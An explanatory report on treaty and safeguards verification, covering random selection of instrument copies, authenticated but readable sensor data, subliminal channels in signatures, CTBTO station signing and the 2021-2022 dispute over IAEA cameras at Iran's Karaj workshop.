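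These procedures are no longer used under any treaty. New START inspections stopped in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, according to a news report in The Republic. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026) reports that President Trump did not accept a Russian proposal to respect the treaty's central limits for another year. On 19 November the American, Russian and Chinese presidents announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but as of December 2026 there were no negotiations on a successor treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).

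### The Los Alamos procedure

The neutron detector rules worked for an instrument that the monitor had built and whose readings both sides could see. An instrument that measures secret properties of a warhead is harder, because the host insists on being the last to inspect it in private. MacArthur and colleagues proposed a six-step procedure for this case in 2012:

1. The two sides design the instrument together, and share as much of the building and testing as they can.
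2. The host certifies several copies, in private if it likes.
3. The monitor picks one copy at random for the measurement and one or more others to take home. Any left over go into storage under both sides' seals, as spares.
4. The monitor examines the copies it took home, using any test it wants.
5. The two sides test the chosen instrument together at the host's facility.
6. They use it for the inspection.

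The Los Alamos procedure reverses the roles in the INF purchase. The monitor takes copies home because the host has had the last private access to the instrument, whereas at the Soviet airports the host took a copy home because the monitor controlled the detectors that inspectors would use. In both cases, one side gives up the right to examine the working instrument freely and gets a supposedly identical one to examine instead.

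The host does not mind which copy the monitor chooses, because it has certified them all. The host loses no secrets when a copy leaves the country, since that copy has never measured a warhead. The monitor can therefore use destructive methods to examine the copy. MacArthur and colleagues point out that even the simplest examination, checking whether a copy matches the documented design, may be very useful.

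The monitor has to choose a copy after the host's last private access, and the host must not be able to predict the choice. Rolling dice would be enough. If the monitor always took the nearest copy, the host would know where to put an altered one.

Step 5 is hard because engineers would normally test such an instrument on a sample it has never measured, and here a realistic sample is several kilograms of plutonium or enriched uranium inside the host's facility. The two sides might produce samples that the host owns and the monitor trusts, but MacArthur and colleagues found it difficult to imagine placing one in the instrument without the host knowing which it was. They also suggested feeding in artificial signals from a pulse generator, which would test everything except the radiation detectors. They knew of no comprehensive study of which on-site tests a host could allow.

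### The odds of getting away with it

How much protection does random selection give? Suppose there are n copies and the host has secretly altered k of them. The monitor uses one copy and takes m others apart, and its examiners never miss an alteration. The host succeeds only if the copy in use is an altered one and all the dismantled copies are clean. The probability of that is

P = (k/n) × C(n − k, m) / C(n − 1, m)

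where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The factor k/n is the chance that the monitor picks an altered copy to use. The rest is the chance that the m copies it dismantles, out of the n − 1 that remain, all come from the n − k clean ones.

With ten copies, of which the monitor dismantles three, the results are as follows:

| Copies altered | Cheat succeeds | Monitor finds an altered copy | Neither |
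|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 30.0% | 60.0% |
| 2 | 13.3% | 53.3% | 33.3% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 70.8% | 16.7% |
| 4 | 9.5% | 83.3% | 7.1% |
| 5 | 6.0% | 91.7% | 2.4% |

The host has its best chance of success, about 13 percent, if it alters two copies. Altering more makes the monitor more likely to use an altered copy, but also more likely to find one. With two altered copies, the host is four times as likely to be caught as to succeed, so a host that worries about being caught might alter only one, or none.

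Neither dismantling more copies nor making more copies helps much by itself. If the monitor dismantled all nine copies it didn't use, a host that had altered one copy would still have a 10 percent chance of that copy being chosen for the measurement. With 20 copies and three dismantled, the host's best chance is still about 12 percent. The monitor has to increase both numbers, and with 20 copies and nine dismantled the chance falls to about 5 percent.

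Repeating the random selection for each inspection would help more. A host that had to beat the ten-copy draw twice would succeed less than 2 percent of the time. But if the chosen instrument stays in service for years, the host has to beat the draw only once.

### A flaw in every copy

These figures assume that the examiners recognise any alteration they come across and that only some of the copies are altered. But a hidden function could be in every copy, perhaps because it was in the original design or in a component from an outside supplier. The monitor would then use a flawed instrument whichever copy it picked, and would be protected only if its examiners found the flaw.

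If taking a copy apart reveals the flaw with probability d, and the examinations are independent, the chance that all m examinations miss it is (1 − d)^m. For d = 0.1 and three dismantled copies, that is about 73 percent. The total number of copies no longer matters, because every copy has the flaw. The monitor would have to dismantle 20 copies to bring the cheat's chance of success below 13 percent, or only three if its examiners improved enough to find the flaw half the time.

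Random selection lets the monitor apply what it learns from one copy to another. According to the slides that accompanied the paper by MacArthur and colleagues, authenticating the copy taken home is equivalent to authenticating the instrument in use if the two remain identical. Altering one copy breaks that condition, but whoever does so risks the monitor picking that copy to inspect. A flaw shared by every copy leaves them identical, so the monitor cannot find it by comparing them.

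Oelrich also reached 73 percent for three inspections, but his calculation is better justified because each new inspection can land on a different missile. A laboratory that misses a flaw in one copy will probably miss it in the next if it uses the same methods. In the worst case, the second and third examinations add nothing, and the flaw escapes detection 90 percent of the time. The monitor can improve its odds by using a different method on each copy, such as cutting open the chips in one and reading out the memory of another.

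A host that could alter every copy would also decide how many to alter based on how good it thought the examiners were. Against perfect examiners, it should alter two copies out of ten. If the examiners find an alteration only one time in ten, it should alter all ten, which gives it about a 73 percent chance of success, compared with about 19 percent if it alters two. The monitor therefore has good reason to keep its methods secret, as Kouzes and colleagues recommended, so that the host doesn't know how many copies to alter.

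Joint development helps more than any other part of the Los Alamos procedure against flaws shared by every copy, because each side's engineers can question every feature of the design. It helps less with a complicated chip that both sides buy from the same manufacturer, because the chip may contain things neither side knows about.

The INF rules handled this problem better because they let inspectors check the detector's results, first against known missiles and then by looking inside a canister. These checks could have exposed a flaw in every copy as easily as a flaw in one. Checking results this way is much harder for a secret measurement on a warhead, because inspectors cannot open the container and look.

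### Custody and cost

Random selection also depends on guarding the copies. MacArthur and colleagues require the host to keep the chosen instrument in its custody from certification until the inspection, because otherwise it cannot be sure the instrument is safe. The monitor has to maintain its own chain of custody over the same instrument from the moment of selection, so that the host cannot alter it. The monitor also has to do the same for the other copies until they reach its laboratory, so that the host cannot replace a bad copy with a good one on the way out of the country.

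The monitor's weak point is the chosen instrument, which stays in the host's facility while the laboratory examines the others. Suppose the host has a 20 percent chance of opening the monitor's seal without leaving a trace. It would then do better to leave all ten copies unaltered and tamper with the chosen one after the selection, since altering copies in advance would give it at most a 13 percent chance of success. The longer the laboratory takes to examine the other copies, the more time the host has to work on the seal.

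The authors' slides call the selection itself "the tip of the iceberg" and list custody of all the copies among the details still to settle. Their paper warns that random selection can become cumbersome and expensive if the parties take it to extremes. It calls for more work on how much extra confidence the parties would get for the money, and acknowledges that people often invoke the method without a good understanding of how it would work in practice.

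The procedure allows the monitor to select individual components instead of whole instruments. This could save money, because the monitor could take apart three circuit boards rather than three complete measuring systems. But somebody has to assemble the chosen components afterwards, and neither side will want the other to do that alone.

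## Sealed sensors and messages the host must be able to read

At Votkinsk and at the missile bases, American inspectors stood beside their instruments and read the results themselves. Inspectors checking a ban on nuclear tests would instead want seismometers, which record ground shaking, to run unattended for years in a country that might be testing in secret. From around 1970, Gustavus Simmons and his colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories worked on how these seismometers could send their readings back to the inspectors.

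Physically protecting the seismometers from tampering was fairly simple. According to *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's 2020 textbook on security engineering, the design put them in a steel tube inside a concrete-filled drill hole. Anyone trying to dig them out would shake the ground, and the seismometers would record it.

The readings still had to cross the host's territory, where the host could change them. The monitor therefore needed proof that each reading came from the sealed station unaltered. The host needed to read everything the station sent, because a rival's sealed device might report on more than earthquakes. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) calls this combination "authentication without secrecy".

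### Three ways to send the number 21

Suppose the station has to report a reading of 21. It could add an agreed ending to the reading, then encrypt both with a secret key that it shares with the monitor. In Simmons's example, the reading takes up 48 bits and the ending is 16 zeros. If the host replaces the encrypted message with another, the monitor's decryption produces 64 more or less random bits, and the chance that the last 16 are all zeros is only 1 in 65,536 (2^16).

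That satisfies the monitor, but the host sees only scrambled digits, which might stand for 21 or for something the station overheard. The monitor can hand over the key afterwards so that the host can check what was sent, but by then any secret in the message has already got out. It can't hand over the key earlier, because the host could use it to encrypt false readings. Simmons saw no way around this with a single key. The host has to trust the monitor until the key arrives, and it risks more with a longer message.

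Alternatively, the station could send the reading openly and attach an authentication code, a short number that depends on both the reading and a secret key. In a toy version, the key is the pair 35 and 12. The station multiplies the reading by 35, adds 12, and takes the remainder after dividing by 97. A reading of 21 gives 747, which has a remainder of 68, so the station sends "21, 68". The monitor repeats the calculation to check the code. A host that wants to report 20 instead has to guess the right code from 97 possibilities.

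The host can now read the 21, but it can't tell whether 68 is really the code or a hidden message, and again it can't have the key in advance. The monitor has the key, so it could invent a reading that looks like an explosion and accuse the host. The host could also dismiss a real explosion as the monitor's invention, and a third country couldn't tell who was lying. Two messages under the same key would also let the host work out both of the toy code's secret numbers, so a station would need a new key for every message. Anderson puts the seismic data at about 100 million bits a day, and gives this volume and the lack of a third party that both sides trusted as the reasons for using digital signatures instead.

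A digital signature uses a secret key for signing and a public key for checking. Anderson says the designers used a system called RSA. In a toy version of RSA, the public key is the number 85, and anyone can check a signature by cubing it, dividing by 85 and seeing whether the remainder matches the reading. Suppose the station sends the reading 21 with the signature 81. The cube of 81 is 531,441, which leaves a remainder of 21 when divided by 85, so the signature is valid.

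To produce the 81, the station raised 21 to the 43rd power and took the remainder after dividing by 85. Anyone who knows that 85 is 5 times 17 can work out the secret number 43. Factoring 85 is easy, but nobody can yet factor a well-chosen number of 600 digits. The host could also pick a signature at random and cube it to find the matching reading, but that reading would be random too. As with encryption, the agreed ending of zeros protects against this, because a random reading is very unlikely to have it.

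The host can have the public key from the start, so it can check every message before passing it on, but it can't forge one. Simmons calls this the "essential" difference from single-key systems. A third country can also check the messages.

### Keeping both sides away from the signing key

A third country can trust a signature only if nobody outside the station could have made it. If the monitor built the station and kept a copy of the secret key, it could still fabricate evidence of an explosion. Anderson adds that a government could disown an embarrassing message by claiming that the official responsible for the key had defected and forged it. The station therefore had to generate its own keys after both sides had sealed it.

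Security then depends on whoever built the station, since a dishonest builder could make it generate keys the builder already knew. Anderson reports several proposals in which one side would make multiple devices and the other would take apart a sample, as in the Los Alamos procedure.

Simmons later found a way to rely less on the builder. In his 1988 paper, *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, he combines two or more authentication channels, so that each participant has to trust only the part it contributed. In the toy example, 21 would carry one signature from a unit the host supplied and another from a unit the monitor supplied. The monitor couldn't fabricate evidence of an explosion without the host's key. If the host published its own key to cast doubt on old messages, the monitor could still trust them, because a forger would also have needed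 the monitor's key.

Simmons claims that an undetectable forgery would require all the participants to collude, and that none of the data has to be secret from anyone. After nearly two decades of work, he believed that "a complete technical solution is in hand". He was addressing a narrower problem than that suggests, because he assumed from the start that the sensors work and that a cheat can only forge, change or resend the data.

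### Counting missiles without showing where they are

Simmons had by then found that a signature could itself be used for spying. In *The history of subliminal channels* (1998), he dates the discovery to 1978, when the United States was considering a scheme to let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. In Anderson's account, giant trucks would move 100 missiles around at random, so that a Soviet first strike would have to destroy all 1,000 silos.

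The United States was the host this time. Each silo would contain a Soviet sensor that detected whether a missile was there, signed a one-bit answer and sent it to Moscow through an American facility. The Soviets could verify the signatures, which the Americans couldn't forge. Klaus Schmeh, in a retelling on ScienceBlogs (2018), adds that the defence company TRW had developed the scheme with the National Security Agency (NSA), and that each sealed unit would contain a Soviet-built cryptographic module. The experts had all approved the scheme by the time it reached Sandia, which was only supposed to help with the hardware.

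The Americans could read each answer and check its signature, but Simmons realised that more than the one agreed bit could still get out if the same answer could have more than one valid signature.

The toy scheme shows why if the checker squares the signature instead of cubing it. Four numbers below 85 now work for a reading of 21:

| Signature | Its square | Remainder after dividing by 85 | Hidden bits |
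|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 361 | 21 | 00 |
| 36 | 1,296 | 21 | 01 |
| 49 | 2,401 | 21 | 10 |
| 66 | 4,356 | 21 | 11 |

The host squares whichever number it receives, gets 21 and finds nothing wrong. But the module's builders can agree beforehand what each number means, as in the last column, and so receive two extra bits with every message. Simmons called this a subliminal channel. His own simplest example uses two secret signing keys and one public key that verifies signatures made with either. The receiver signs the message again with each secret key to find out which one the sender used.

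Each hidden bit halves the number of silos where a missile might be. Nine bits can distinguish only 512 silos, but ten can distinguish 1,024, enough for all 1,000. With ten hidden bits in each "missile" answer, the Soviets would have had to aim at 100 silos instead of 1,000. Simmons recalls that at first only a couple of bits could be sent this way. Two bits would narrow the search for a missile to about 250 silos, but a module that stayed in the same silo could send the other eight bits of the silo's number in its next four answers.

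The Soviets would also have needed some way to tell where each module was. In Schmeh's account, each module held a serial number for its silo, but only the Americans knew which silo the number referred to. This may be part of why the NSA, according to Schmeh, accepted that the method worked in theory but thought it would be easy to prevent in practice.

Some of the history is uncertain. Schmeh writes that the SALT II arms limitation agreement of 1979 restricted the United States to 100 Minuteman missiles. One of his readers objected that it required no cut in Minuteman missiles, and Schmeh wondered whether Simmons had confused them with the newer MX. Simmons's 1998 paper names the Minuteman, but it describes only a plan under consideration the year before the agreement. The mathematics is the same for either missile. The United States never used the scheme, and Schmeh reports that Simmons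 attributed this to the cost rather than to the flaw he had found.

### Larger hidden messages, and a partial remedy

Newer signature schemes made the channel much wider. In one by Taher ElGamal, the signer chooses a new random number r for every message m. The public values are a prime p and a number w, and the signer's secret key is u. The signature consists of two numbers, x and y, where

x = w^r mod p, and y is chosen so that m = ux + ry mod (p − 1).

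Simmons replaced the random r with a hidden message. Anyone can still verify the signature in the usual way, but a receiver who knows u can also recover the hidden message as (m − ux)/y mod (p − 1). The hidden message can be about as long as the open one, and an outsider sees nothing odd because r should look random.

Anderson describes a cruder method that works even if the receiver doesn't know the secret key. It uses the Digital Signature Algorithm, an American standard related to ElGamal's scheme. The module tries random numbers until ten agreed bits of the signature match the silo's number, which takes an average of 1,024 attempts. The host might notice if the same ten bits appeared in every signature from a silo, so a careful cheat would scramble them differently each time.

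Simmons once thought that hiding a message had to weaken authentication, because each hidden bit used up one bit of the code. These newer schemes had spare bits, so they could hide a message without weakening authentication. By 1998 he thought that the most popular ones might hide a couple of hundred bits.

Anderson recommends a signature scheme that leaves the signer no choice, such as RSA. In the toy version with cubes, 81 is the only valid signature for 21, so it can't carry anything extra. This closes the channel in the signature, but the host also has to consider the message itself. Simmons's host compares each message with the answer it already knows to be correct. That works for a missile sensor, since the Americans knew which silos were full. But the last digits of a seismic reading are mostly noise, which the host can't predict, so a doctored seismometer could hide a message there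 under any signature scheme.

Sandia's own engineers at least once chose a signature scheme that uses random numbers. In the early 1990s, Draelos's *Public-key data authentication for treaty verification* described a module for signing treaty data with the American Digital Signature Standard, the scheme in Anderson's example. A host could accept such a module if it could confirm how the module picked its random numbers, but checking the signatures alone wouldn't be enough.

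### Cameras and cables at the factory gates

The INF Memorandum allowed data authentication devices at Votkinsk but left their details for later. The US State Department's *START Treaty Annex 9 to the Inspection Protocol* goes further and lists the equipment for monitoring factory gates. The American list includes data authentication devices at the main gate, the road exits, the perimeter and the operations centre. The Soviet list has none, although the Soviet cameras and sensors also sent data to an operations centre by cable.

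The American monitors worked in an operations centre at the main gate, and many of their cameras were far away. Someone could have cut a cable and fed in a recording of an empty road. The annex says authentication devices "may" confirm the signals at the main gate and along the perimeter, but "shall" confirm them at the road exits. The stricter rule makes sense if the exits were often unattended. The annex provides shelters there for when monitors are present, and seals for gates not in use.

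It also protects the host's ability to read what leaves the site. Both countries' monitors had to send their data, including photographs, unencrypted over two dedicated telephone lines or by satellite, and could not use the ordinary commercial line. The two sides also had to agree on each camera's fixed field of view, so the host knew in advance what the pictures would show.

For warhead monitoring, engineers have proposed letting the host see the data before the monitor does. *Novel Authentication* (Benz, Tolk and Tanner, 2014) describes a "Red Box" that checks that data came from authentic monitoring equipment, signs it and passes it to the host. The host reviews the data and forwards it to the monitor. The host could still hold back an unfavorable message, but if the messages were numbered, the monitor would see that one was missing. A Sandia National Laboratories protocol (2019) for door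 switches, cameras and other sensors includes such a counter, which also reveals when an old message is sent again.

### Stations that the host runs itself

Negotiators finished the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996. It has never entered into force, but its organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, already collects data from a worldwide network of monitoring stations. A 1996 Sandia report, *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, recommended public-key signatures at every critical station in such a multilateral system. These signatures let many governments check the same data without sharing a secret key.

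Unlike Simmons's borehole, these stations have local operators, who run them and do much of the work of managing the keys. The CTBTO supplies software that can collect, sign, store and transmit a station's data. Miljanovic, Marty and colleagues report in *Improvements to the Standard Station Interface (SSI) software* that they added an elliptic-curve version of the Digital Signature Algorithm to it. In April 2026, the CTBTO's *Technical Training for PKI Operators for IMS Radionuclide and Waveform Stations* covered how to generate a pair of keys, apply for a certificate and install it. A certificate is a signed statement of who owns a public key, so everyone who relies on the signatures also relies on whoever issues the certificates.

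At some stations the digitizer, which turns the seismometer's electrical signal into numbers, also signs the data. The course covered commercial digitizers from Guralp, Nanometrics and Kinemetrics. Guralp Systems' *CD1.1 User Manual* describes how a digitizer generates its own keys and signs each block of data, with a script that lets an unmanned station do this automatically. Sandia's *Data Authentication Demonstration for Radionuclide Stations* (1999) had shown that a station that samples the air for radioactive traces could change its keys on command.

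The elliptic-curve version also uses a random number for each signature, so it could carry a subliminal channel. This is probably not a serious worry here, because the host operates the station and can choose where to put it, and an earthquake sensor far from any military site collects little secret information that could leak.

Signatures are also slower than secret-key codes and need a system of certificates. In *Methodology For Monitoring the Correctness Of the Transmission Of Data*, Mukhortova and Afonin suggest that the tablets inspectors would carry during a visit to a suspected test site use codes for most of the data and signatures for critical evidence. A code can't settle a later dispute about who sent what, because everyone who can check it can also produce it.

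### Genuine messages that are false

A reading can have a valid signature and still be wrong. If the ground shakes at 50 and the seismometer measures 21, the station will sign 21, and every check in the toy example will pass.

A host could also cause this without a hidden switch, by mounting the seismometer on something soft, turning down its sensitivity or swapping the cable between the sensor and the digitizer. It could hold a photograph in front of a camera, or put a decoy in a silo to set off a missile detector. None of these requires stealing a key or breaking the cryptography. The same is true of signed data from a plant operator's instruments, and of attestation, a chip's signed statement about its identity and the software it runs.

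Signing data as close as possible to the sensor leaves less cable where a cheater could alter the data before it is signed. Sandia's 2019 protocol signs all data at the source, inside an enclosure that destroys the secret key if it detects tampering. This protects the electronics, but a camera with an intact key will still sign an image of a photograph held in front of its lens.

The borehole station had a better defence, because the concrete protected the seismometers as well as the key, and the seismometers could detect digging. Anderson adds that the design included random inspections. At the CTBTO's stations, where the host has unsupervised access to the sensor, the best protection probably comes from other countries' stations. A large underground explosion shakes the ground far beyond the border, so those stations would record it and the host would have to explain why its own seismometer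 had not.

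## Iran's suspicion of IAEA cameras at Karaj

On 23 June 2021, an attack damaged a workshop at Karaj, west of Tehran, where Iran made parts for the centrifuges that enrich uranium. Iran, which blamed Israel, removed the IAEA's four surveillance cameras from the workshop, refused for months to let the agency replace them, and eventually said it was investigating whether the attackers had used them. Iran was suggesting that a monitor's cameras had helped someone attack the site, which went beyond the Soviet and American worry that a rival's equipment might spy on them.

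The cameras were there because of the 2015 nuclear deal, in which Iran accepted far more monitoring than its basic safeguards agreement with the IAEA required. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran stopped allowing the extra monitoring on 23 February 2021. Two days earlier, the IAEA and Iran had agreed on a stopgap, which the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, described to its governing board in *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021). The cameras would keep recording, but the IAEA would see the recordings only if the parties restored the deal, and could then fill in what it had missed. After an extension, the arrangement expired on 24 June, the day after the attack.

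### The missing recording

On 9 July, the IAEA asked to see what had happened to its cameras. Iran showed them to inspectors on 4 September, at a site belonging to the Atomic Energy Organization of Iran. One camera was in pieces, another was badly damaged, and two looked intact. The inspectors recovered the storage media from three cameras and sealed them without examining them further, so they couldn't tell whether the data was readable. The destroyed camera's storage medium and recording unit were not among the remains, and the IAEA asked Iran to find them.

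Iran's atomic energy organisation later insisted that the sabotage had destroyed the records (Masterson, 2022, *Iran, IAEA Resolve Access Dispute*). Grossi found their disappearance "very strange". Either side could be right. An attack that wrecks a camera can also destroy its memory, but some fragments would probably remain, and Iran had sole access to the wreckage for ten weeks.

The missing recording probably mattered less than the six months after the attack, when the workshop had no IAEA cameras. The recording would have shown one camera's view for at most four months, from the start of the stopgap to the attack. Masterson cites a Wall Street Journal report that Iran restarted the workshop in August and had made parts for more than 170 advanced centrifuges by mid-November. In a 2022 report, also titled *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran*, the IAEA accepted that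 it could never fully reconstruct Iran's production of these parts since February 2021.

On 12 September 2021, Iran agreed to let inspectors service "the identified equipment" and replace its storage media, which would stay in Iran under both sides' seals. The inspectors did this everywhere except Karaj, where Iran turned them away on 26 September. Grossi told the board that the refusal broke the agreement. Iran's envoy, Kazem Gharibabadi, replied that Karaj was still under security and judicial investigation, and that the word "identified" was meant to exclude it, according to RNZ (2021). The sentence in the agreement that mentions "the identified equipment" doesn't name any sites, so its wording alone doesn't show who was right.

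In a letter of 28 October, Iran denied any legal obligation to let inspectors replace the cameras and said it was investigating "whether the terrorists have used the agency cameras to launch an attack", as quoted in Arms Control Today's *Iran Continues Blocking IAEA Access*. Grossi "categorically" rejected the idea in his November report, according to The New Arab's *IAEA denies its cameras had role in Iran nuclear site attack* (2021).

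### How an IAEA camera works

An IAEA camera has to work for months in a building that the host controls, usually with no inspector present. The IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011) describes two generations of cameras. The older cameras use a digital module called the DCM 14, which authenticates and encrypts each image and stores it inside the camera housing. A self-contained version could store up to 150,000 images on a two-gigabyte memory card, enough for a picture every 52 seconds for three months. Inspectors set the interval so that the camera takes at least two pictures of any item being moved, which also shows the direction it went.

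The IAEA planned to start replacing these cameras with the Next Generation Surveillance System in 2012. The newer camera keeps its optical sensor, critical electronics and cryptographic keys in a sealed core inside a tamper-indicating housing. The IAEA says an active mechanism in the core detects tampering. Technicians from outside the agency can replace other parts of the camera without casting doubt on the authenticity of its images.

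Simmons wanted the host to be able to read everything a treaty sensor sent. The IAEA generally doesn't give states detailed data from its own equipment, reasoning that a host that knew exactly what an instrument had measured could exploit its inaccuracies. Encryption also protects the host's industrial secrets from outsiders who intercept the data. States have a right to know what kind of information the equipment transmits, but they must take the agency's word for what a particular encrypted file contains.

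Whether a camera transmits depends on how the IAEA installs it. A DCM 14 camera can send images once connected to a communications server, and the newer system can send them over a remote link where the state allows it. According to somewhat older figures in the IAEA's *Equipment Used in Safeguards*, about 420 of the agency's 1,250 cameras had a remote connection to headquarters. The IAEA must visit cameras without a regular connection at least every three months. Grossi invoked that rule in August 2021, when he asked for access to the equipment covered by the stopgap.

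### Could the cameras have helped the attackers?

Grossi answered Iran's suspicions at a press conference on 17 December 2021, where he showed reporters a similar camera. He said a cyberattack was "not possible" because the camera was not connected to a general network or computer. He also pointed out where the data and batteries were and showed how physical tampering would leave a trace, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief shows off Iran style nuke monitoring camera*.

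The lack of a connection is good evidence against the idea that somebody hacked the cameras from abroad and watched the workshop live. Iran could also check for a connection itself by looking for cables and radio signals. But the lack of one only shows how the IAEA had set up these cameras, since similar ones in other countries do transmit.

The seals help the IAEA find out whether Iran has opened a camera, but they give Iran very little evidence about what the agency or the manufacturer put inside before closing it. Grossi's explanation therefore covered why the IAEA could authenticate its cameras, but not whether Iran could certify them, which is what Iran was asking. China later raised the same question about Nvidia's AI chips.

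Grossi also said that the cameras were commercially available, according to DT Next's *IAEA showcases new surveillance cameras to be placed at Iran's nuclear site* (2021). That would have reassured Iran more if it could have bought an identical camera anonymously. In 2011, the IAEA had written that repeated searches had found no suitable off-the-shelf system, and that the closest products would need modifying. According to Hadfi's *Next Generation Surveillance System (NGSS)* (2014), commercial vendors helped develop the newer camera, and independent third parties assessed whether suppliers were reliable. Such assessments mainly protect the IAEA, and they help a suspicious host only if it trusts the assessors.

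Attackers might also have learned the workshop's layout from images that reached the IAEA before February 2021. The cameras' seals and lack of a network connection would not have prevented that. But attackers could have learned it in other ways, and Iran's letter reported no finding, only an investigation. In December, the Iranian outlet Nournews announced that Iran had completed its security checks on the damaged cameras and would let the IAEA replace them. Iran would have been very unlikely to allow new cameras if the checks had shown that the old ones helped the attackers.

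### Examining a sample camera

On 15 December, Grossi and Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, agreed that the IAEA would provide a sample camera and related technical information on 19 December. Iranian security and judicial officials would analyse the camera in the presence of IAEA inspectors, and the agency would install new cameras at Karaj before the end of the month. The IAEA reported the agreement to its board on 15 December. Iran said its technical inspections began on the agreed day, according to Israel Hayom's *Iran says inspecting new IAEA surveillance cameras for nuclear site* (2021).

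In such an examination, the host's technicians can compare the parts with the documentation, look for an antenna or a radio, and measure whether the camera emits signals while it runs. They are much less likely to find a function that is hidden inside a chip or that somebody activates later.

The result also applies to the cameras installed in the workshop only if they are the same as the sample. Under the agreement, the IAEA provided the sample, so if it had wanted to plant a transmitter at Karaj, it could have given Iran a clean camera to examine. The Soviet side had avoided this problem by choosing which of three American neutron detectors to buy. Iran could likewise have asked for five cameras, picked one to examine and let the IAEA install the other four.

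Iran's officials also had less time and privacy than the Soviet technicians, who had 30 days with a detector they owned. The deadline for installing the new cameras left Iran at most 12 days to examine them, with inspectors present. The inspectors' presence protected the IAEA, because a host that can dismantle a camera in private may learn how to defeat its seals. But it probably also made the examination shallower, as it had at Votkinsk.

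The sample camera had never been at Karaj, so it could provide no evidence about the June attack. The four original cameras were much better evidence. Iran had held them for ten weeks without inspectors present, and two of them looked intact. Iranian technicians could have searched those two for a transmitter, though opening them should have left a trace.

Grossi told Iran International that checking cameras before installation was nothing new and that other countries routinely did it. The IAEA installed the replacements in December, so Iran presumably found nothing in the sample that it was willing to use as grounds for refusing them. The examination was still useful because it let Iran drop its objection without taking the agency's word.

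### Monitoring equipment as leverage

Iranian officials also gave reasons for withholding access that were unrelated to how the cameras worked. In September 2021, Eslami said the other parties to the nuclear deal had not kept their commitments, so there was no need for the cameras, according to The Independent. In a post reproduced by EA WorldView (2021), Gharibabadi wrote that Iran's decisions on monitoring equipment rested on "political rather than legal considerations". Another Iranian envoy said the IAEA would get no camera data unless the deal was fully restored, according to Tasnim's *JCPOA Revival Precondition for IAEA Access to Surveillance Camera Data*.

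Iran had a reasonable case. It had accepted the extra cameras as part of a deal, the United States had abandoned the deal, and somebody had then attacked one of the monitored sites. The IAEA replied that Iran had agreed to keep the equipment running and was now causing gaps in the record that nobody could fill later. Neither side could settle this dispute by examining the cameras.

The replacement cameras stayed at Karaj for about a month. In January 2022, Iran moved some of the manufacturing equipment to Isfahan, where it let the IAEA install cameras. The agency sealed the machines that remained at Karaj and removed its cameras from the site, according to a summary of Murphy (2022), *Iran Moves Centrifuge Parts Production Out Of Disputed Workshop, IAEA Says*. By early April, Iran had moved the sealed machines to Natanz, and the IAEA (2022) confirmed that the seals were still in place. Iran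 then asked the agency to install cameras there. The IAEA reported that its inspectors finished the installation on 12 April and removed the seals.

This weakened the IAEA's position. Inspectors had been able to tell at once from an intact seal that a machine was idle, but they were not allowed to see the cameras' recordings. At Isfahan, the agency could not even confirm whether production had begun.

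On 8 June 2022, Iran announced it would remove the monitoring equipment that its basic safeguards agreement did not require. This included 27 cameras, a device that measured uranium enrichment at Natanz and a flow meter at a heavy water plant. Inspectors took down the first cameras the next day and stored them on site, with their data, under IAEA seals. Grossi said he might still be able to check Iran's declarations against the recordings if the equipment was back in place within three to four weeks. After that, the agency would need much stricter inspections.

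Iran had asked for new cameras only two months before it decided to remove cameras, so fear of hacking doesn't explain the decision well. In the part of its letter that the IAEA quoted, Iran justified the removal by citing the limits of its legal commitments. Its suspicion in late 2021 may still have been sincere, since a state that has just been attacked has good reason to examine every foreign device at the site. But refusing access could both protect against compromised devices and limit monitoring, and the IAEA could not tell from outside how much each purpose mattered.

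Keeping the recordings in Iran strengthened this leverage. The more the cameras recorded, the more the IAEA stood to lose if Iran withheld the data or stopped the recording. If the cameras had regularly sent their images to Vienna, Iran could still have removed the cameras, but the IAEA would have kept the images already sent. Regular transmission would also have given Iran more reason to worry about where the images went.

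The monitoring problem has since grown well beyond cameras. The IAEA has had no access to the nuclear sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026). In September 2026, 23 members of the agency's board voted to report Iran to the UN Security Council, while Russia, China and Niger voted against, according to CNN's *Cameras disabled, inspectors blocked* (2026).

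In November, Iran told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the American president was threatening further attacks, according to Naharnet's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*. Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) reports that Iran's ambassador said blaming Iran for the disruption reversed cause and effect. If any recordings are still under seal at the bombed sites, the IAEA cannot read them or check the seals.

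## Equipment shared by the IAEA and plant operators

At Karaj, the IAEA supplied the cameras and the host country doubted them. At some civil plants, the IAEA instead relies on instruments that belong to the plant's operator or the national authority, an arrangement it calls joint use. Under joint use, the party with the most to gain from a false reading may own the instrument and work next to it every day.

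The IAEA's standard agreement with states pushes it in this direction. As Tolk and Zendel (2009), in *Considerations for Joint Use of Equipment*, point out, the agency has to make full use of the state's own system of accounting for nuclear material and avoid unnecessary duplication. They also give four practical reasons:

- The operator's equipment may provide data that the IAEA could not get from equipment of its own.
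- The parties can share the cost of buying, maintaining and running the equipment.
- Inspections may be less of a burden on the plant.
- Inspectors and technicians may receive less radiation.

Ross, Baldwin and colleagues write in *Verifiable Process Monitoring Through Enhanced Data Authentication* that there is often also no room for a second set of sensors, or no safe way to install one.

Tolk and Zendel then list five reasons against:

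- People may doubt that the IAEA's conclusions are independent.
- The IAEA may find it difficult to ensure that the data are genuine and complete.
- An operator that knows exactly how an instrument performs may find it easier to defeat.
- An operator that can read the instrument's data directly has a similar advantage.
- Authentication may cost more than the IAEA saves by sharing.

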